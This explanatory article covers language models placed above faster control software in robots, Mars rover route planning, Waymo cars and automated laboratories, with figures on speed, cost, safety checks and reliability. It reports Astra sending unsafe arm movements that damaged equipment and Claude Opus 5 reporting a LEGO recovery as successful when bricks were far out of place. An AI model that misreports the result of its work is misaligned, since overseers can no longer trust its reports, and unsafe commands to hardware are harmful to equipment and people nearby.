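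A robot can do without new software only because its lowest layer already has controllers that accept a speed or a position and carry it out. The disagreement is therefore about the middle layer, the VLA or learned skill that turns "pick up the cup" into a path for the gripper.

### Seconds and dollars

Delay is the most obvious reason to keep that layer. Berman and colleagues logged how long the models took to respond, without making a formal study of it:

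| Type of turn | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Text only, no reasoning | 2 to 8 seconds |
| One or two images, no reasoning | 5 to 15 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7, high reasoning | 15 to 60 seconds, sometimes up to 180 |

If putting a cup in a cupboard takes 30 decisions and each takes ten seconds, the decisions alone take five minutes. That may be acceptable overnight in a laboratory, but most people would find it too slow in a kitchen.

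Extra reasoning time often did not help. For the Claude models, it made no major difference to arm control, with or without a VLA, so a robot could use the faster setting for many of these tasks.

Control of legged robots is much further from real time. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot tested Astra on several kinds of robot. For 30 seconds of humanoid walking, Astra needed 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulated physics was paused during every call. Astra would have to be about 330 times as fast to keep up, even though pretrained controllers were coordinating the body.

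Language models will get faster, but their speed would have to double eight or nine times to close the gap of 200 to 400 times that Berman and colleagues measured. The slowest answers also matter for keeping a robot balanced, and some took three minutes. A model in a data centre depends on the network, so the robot needs something on board that can keep it upright when the connection drops.

Cost is also a problem. Each of Toloka's episodes with Astra guiding the gripper cost about $5, so ten small jobs a day would cost $50. Part of this is waste. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes Astra agents that used 65% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, with a 14% higher success rate. If tokens made up the whole cost, the same saving would reduce $5 to $1.75. A small VLA running on the robot still needs chips and electricity, but there is no separate charge for each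 job.

### Broken hardware

Reliability is the strongest reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues had planned to test Astra on real arms as well, but stopped because it kept issuing unreasonable or unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. The classical software checked that each target was within reach but didn't guarantee a path free of collisions.

In simulation, a bad movement only causes one failed episode, so success rates alone don't measure the risk it would pose on a real robot. A controller with a force limit or a proper collision check would have blocked some of these movements, regardless of what chose them.

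According to *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经, several companies that build robot models broadly agree that Astra is strong at understanding and at planning long tasks, but is slow, uses many tokens and cannot do fine work. These companies sell a competing product, so their assessment deserves some scepticism. Several are nevertheless building their own systems around Astra, with faster layers below it for motion and balance.

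*VICTR* (2026), a paper on a different kind of robot policy, reaches a similar conclusion from a pilot study. In the study, Astra received images from three cameras and sent the arms one to three seconds of motion at a time. The paper rates Astra as a capable planner but says policies trained for robots are still better at physical execution.

The language model and the controller can also share the motion. In Galbot's tests, Astra corrected the target and brought the gripper into a good position, then the VLA π0.5 handled the contact. Together they succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks, which can't be compared with Astra's 22.5% because that figure covers all 42 tasks. The division suits their strengths, because Astra did badly on precision while the VLA may not identify which object the person meant.

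### A controller that the model writes

Engineers can also have the language model write the separate controller. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Astra had to play an 88-key piano with two simulated hands. No language model can choose finger positions quickly enough to do this, so Astra wrote a program that sent 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds, and improved it over many practice runs in the simulator.

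The finished robot still has two layers, a slow model above a fast program. It differs from SayCan in who made the lower layer. SayCan's picking skill needed months of human demonstrations. Toropov estimates that a classical program that once took several engineers months now takes one person a couple of evenings.

So far this works best where a simulator is accurate and mistakes do no damage. Toloka's program failed on clamps, and none of the controllers that models wrote for Berman and colleagues could get a humanoid off the floor. For balance and contact, robots in late 2026 still mostly rely on policies that people trained for the purpose.

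## How is the split used on Mars, on roads and in laboratories?

Engineers now place a language model or a VLM above faster software for Mars rovers, cars and laboratories. A stranded rover, a car crash or a ruined set of samples is harder to put right than a misplaced bracket at the Mercedes-Benz factory. The three settings differ most in the time available to check the model's output before something moves. It can be hours for a rover, a fraction of a second for a car, and almost anything in between for a laboratory.

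### A route planned on Earth

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on routes that Claude had planned. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), no AI had planned a drive on another world before. (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which leads the rover's operations.)

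A signal took about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody could steer it in real time. For 28 years, human drivers have planned Mars routes as chains of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and seen the results only afterwards. The work is slow because mistakes can be permanent. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never moved again.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude made the plan. JPL's engineers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed overhead images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, along with slope data from elevation models. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised its waypoints. It wrote the plan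 in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had created for an earlier Mars mission.

Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover. This simulation covered more than 500,000 variables and predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the way. Like a program that verifies a PDDL plan, it only has to test a route it has been given.

The rover's drivers also reviewed the plan and made minor changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, they split it more precisely, because ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't received showed the ripples more clearly. They might well have missed the need for this change if they had only looked again at the orbital images Claude used. NASA JPL describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", which seems to be true only of the draft.

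Once the rover sets off, its own software has to handle any errors in the plan. The lower layer includes AutoNav, which steers around obstacles between waypoints and, according to ScienceAlert, can process images and plan while the rover is moving. AutoNav can't plan far ahead because it has only the views from the rover's cameras. Claude had a view of the whole field, but one that didn't show every ripple.

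The rover's low speed makes this arrangement workable. The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of 1.6 metres a minute. If the rover got into trouble, its pictures would take twenty minutes to reach Earth, and a command to stop would take another twenty to reach the rover. At its average speed, it would cover about 66 metres in that time. People can therefore stop a bad plan easily before they send it, but hardly at all afterwards.

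The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. That is plausible, but two successful drives give little evidence of how often Claude's routes would fail. A planner that produced a bad route one time in five would still complete two drives successfully 64% of the time, even if nobody checked its work.

### Half a second on the road

Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres per second. If the brakes can slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs this distance to stop:

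v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres

That leaves 6.2 metres, or about 0.45 seconds, to detect the child, choose an action and check it. In Berman and colleagues' robot tests, models typically took 5 to 15 seconds to answer when given an image, and the car travels 69 metres in 5 seconds.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, therefore doesn't use a VLM for moment-to-moment control. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two routes from the sensors to a decision:

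| Part | Job | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion encoder | Combines camera, lidar and radar readings into objects and other information about the scene | Yes |
| Driving VLM | Interprets rare or complicated scenes from camera images | Yes, with Google's Gemini |
| World decoder | Predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car | Yes |
| Validation layer | Checks every proposed path | At least partly |

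The sensor fusion encoder handles the case of the child. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gave a similar example of an object that appears from behind a parked car, and said that "milliseconds really matter."

The VLM handles scenes that require more understanding. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the encoder may find nothing in the way. The VLM can recognise that driving past is a bad idea and send a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route, but it doesn't choose the steering angle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls these signals "hints" and adds that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own.

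A Waymo car has to keep driving whether or not the VLM has produced an output yet, whereas SayCan's robot did nothing until the language model had chosen a skill.

Waymo trains models that are too big to run in the car, then trains smaller ones that can run there to reproduce their behaviour, a method called distillation. The system's learned parts pass learned vectors to each other, as Helix's two networks do, but they also produce an explicit list of objects and road features. Software can check a path against this list much more easily than against a vector.

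### The check inside the car

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, as saying, "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". To guard against this, Waymo's validation layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks one or risks a collision. The check is automated because the car has no driver who could make it in half a second.

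Waymo describes the checking layer as "AI-based" and says that it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it seems to be more than a short, fixed formula like the one that slows a gripper near a person. The limits may be fixed while the judgment about whether a path will break them is learned, in which case the check can be wrong too.

Waymo calls the validation layer independent, but lists signals for validating paths among the outputs of the world decoder, which also proposes the paths. If the layer and the decoder rely on the same list of objects, the layer can't check a path against a pedestrian missing from that list. Waymo may have separate detection for this purpose, but its two accounts don't describe any. They also don't give a figure for how often the layer rejects a path.

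Most of the checking has to happen before the car goes on the road. Waymo drives tens of billions of simulated miles, in which other traffic reacts to what the car does, unlike in a replay of recorded traffic. It also uses a separate model, the Critic, to look for bad driving in simulation and on real roads. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving model might be "grading its own homework". Some of that concern remains, because Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model.

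### What the crash statistics measure

Waymo reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives reductions of 82% to 92% for three types of crash over more than 170 million miles, up to December 2025. The company has since passed 200 million miles.

These figures, which come from the company itself, are impressive, but they reflect the whole service, including its sensors, its detailed maps and its choice of where to drive. The comparison with human drivers can't show what the VLM or the validation layer contributes, because a car with a much simpler design might have done nearly as well, or far worse. Measuring that would require comparing the same car with and without the component, as Ahn and colleagues did for SayCan when they removed its value functions.

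### Instruments with limits built in

Unlike Waymo, laboratories often have time to wait for a language model, but their instruments come from different manufacturers and have no common way to take its commands. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting AI models to instruments and robots. The standard began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the standard also works with other companies' models.

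Each device gets a driver, a piece of software that accepts simple commands such as "read the temperature" or "set the temperature". The owner adds information in ordinary language, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the model may adjust and which safety limits apply. A manufacturer could, for example, limit the speeds and angles of a heavy arm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*.

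The model can send commands one at a time and look at each result. When the work is too long or too fast for that, it can write a program that runs by itself. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had learned how the adjustments worked. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

### Recovering a laser's frequency

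The most detailed test comes from QuEra, a company whose quantum computers use lasers to control atoms. Each laser has to stay at an exact frequency, and layers of feedback hold it there. After a large enough disturbance, the laser can settle at a neighbouring frequency. The feedback then holds it at that wrong frequency, so the laser appears to be working normally.

QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that the company's engineers had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script that could handle only the failures they had thought of. They then let Claude experiment on a real test system. Claude proposed a recovery method, tried it, read the instruments and revised the method, often overnight. People set the scope, reviewed every step and more than once stopped Claude from pursuing an approach that looked right but wasn't.

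The finished program recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%) across seven kinds of disturbance. It took between 0.9 and about 14 seconds, while an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes. It also recovered the laser all 43 times that it slipped without anyone disturbing it, though with so few cases the true failure rate could be as high as 7%. In the five failed trials, the program correctly reported that it hadn't succeeded, because it checks the laser against an absolute measure of wavelength. SayCan added "pick up the coke can" to its prompt without any such check.

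Claude is not involved when this program runs. The program is ordinary code that engineers can read, and it runs above lower-level feedback loops that react within microseconds. The hardware interface separately enforces each device's limits and emergency stops, whatever the model or its program commands.

In a second project, Claude stayed involved and tuned the 12 settings that determine how well the laser holds its frequency. If a change made the laser lose its frequency, the software reversed it. Before the tuning, the laser lost its frequency 1.6 times an hour. Afterwards, it ran for about 19 hours without losing it, a period in which the old rate would have produced about 30 losses.

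### Mistakes that stay within the limits

Device limits reliably stop some errors. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the early tests by the company noze, reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. However, six is a small number, and all the faults concerned whether the equipment was ready, not whether the experiment made sense.

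Claude ran into a problem of that second sort at the biotechnology company Genentech, where it was coordinating a pipetting machine, a robot arm and a plate reader to measure protein. Some samples foamed, and the bubbles caused errors. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, also reports that Claude treated the errors as software faults and tried again in the same well, which made more foam. Experts had to explain that it should move to a clean well and mix less.

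Nothing suggests that any single attempt broke a device limit. A limit on pipetting speed can protect the pipette, but it gives the model no information about whether the sample is foaming. Retrying was the wrong response for the same reason as it is with a can that has rolled under a cabinet, and here each attempt also made the next one less likely to work.

The limits also depend on the people who enter them. If somebody enters the wrong weight for an arm, the model will plan with it. A speed limit also offers little protection if an intruder can change it, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* notes that Anthropic's announcement gives no details on matters such as permissions, network isolation and audit logs.

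### A simulated biology laboratory

The benchmark in *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models handle physical work when a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, checks their commands. One of its 11 groups of tasks is set in a simulated automated biology laboratory. The model sees the laboratory through cameras and chooses one operation at a time, such as drawing up liquid or moving a plate. Before each operation, the harness checks the volume, the risk of contamination, the order of the devices, and whether the model has looked at the scene recently enough. If the result is uncertain, the model has to look again before retrying.

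Twelve combinations of model and harness had average scores between 59% and 85%. Getting the right liquids in the right places counts for 30% of the score, and the rest covers things like checking by camera, recovering from faults, efficiency and safety. A run that missed the scientific goal completely could still score 70% by doing everything else perfectly, so these scores are not success rates.

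The harness mattered about as much as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 85% with one harness and 68% with another, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 59% to 74%. Each score comes from at most 10 to 30 cases, so some variation may be luck.

Dai and colleagues used a different task, simulated LEGO building, to test whether models notice when something goes physically wrong. Bricks that are a few millimetres out of line don't lock together, so they can slip or fall. GPT-6 Astra recovered fully in four of ten cases and Claude Opus 5 in five of ten. The remaining categories don't add up to ten for either model, perhaps because some runs had no such problem and others had several, so these numbers aren't a good basis for ranking the two.

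Astra fetched a brick that had fallen off the platform and carried on correctly. In another run, it classed a drift of 21 millimetres as minor settling and kept using the old coordinates. Opus 5 detected that a base brick had turned upside down, but put it back still upside down and built on top of it. It also reported one recovery as successful when the supporting bricks were about 7 centimetres out of place.

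A drift of 21 millimetres is larger than the width of a standard LEGO brick, so a simple program that compares measured positions with planned ones could have caught it. QuEra's program checks wavelength in a similar way. A program could check for foam in a sample too, but somebody would first have to decide what it should measure.

### How time shapes the division of work

| | Mars | Road | Laboratory |
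|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Hours before sending | A fraction of a second | Seconds to a whole night |
| The model decides | The route | What an unusual scene means | The next step, or a program for many steps |
| What checks it | Simulation and the rover's drivers | The validation layer | Device limits, measurements and experts |
| What carries it out | The rover's driving software | Faster learned models and the car's controls | The instruments and their feedback loops |
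| Who can stop it | Drivers before sending, then only the rover's software | The validation layer | People, device limits and emergency stops |

When hours are available, people can check each plan. JPL's drivers looked at the corridor the rover was about to enter, with better pictures than Claude had. Waymo's engineers can't check each turn, so they test the driving model on billions of simulated miles and leave the checking of individual turns to software. The car needs this check on board even when the driving model is very good, because good average results don't guarantee that the next turn is safe.

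QuEra's engineers took an intermediate approach. They tested a fixed program 700 times, and it then runs unchanged. A language model that chose each step afresh might do something it had never done in testing. However, the fixed program can handle only the kinds of disturbance that its tests and design cover.

The consequences of waiting also differ. A parked rover loses some research time while people argue about a waypoint, but a car that stops in a fast lane to wait for a VLM may cause a crash. In QuEra's laboratory, Claude often paused before actions it judged even slightly risky, and noze reports that some experiments sat idle all night because nobody was there to approve them. The team preferred that to an agent that wasn't cautious enough. The same caution would be less useful at the University of Washington, where an agent watches a reaction that copies DNA and has to stop it at the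 right moment, because an approval the next morning would come too late.
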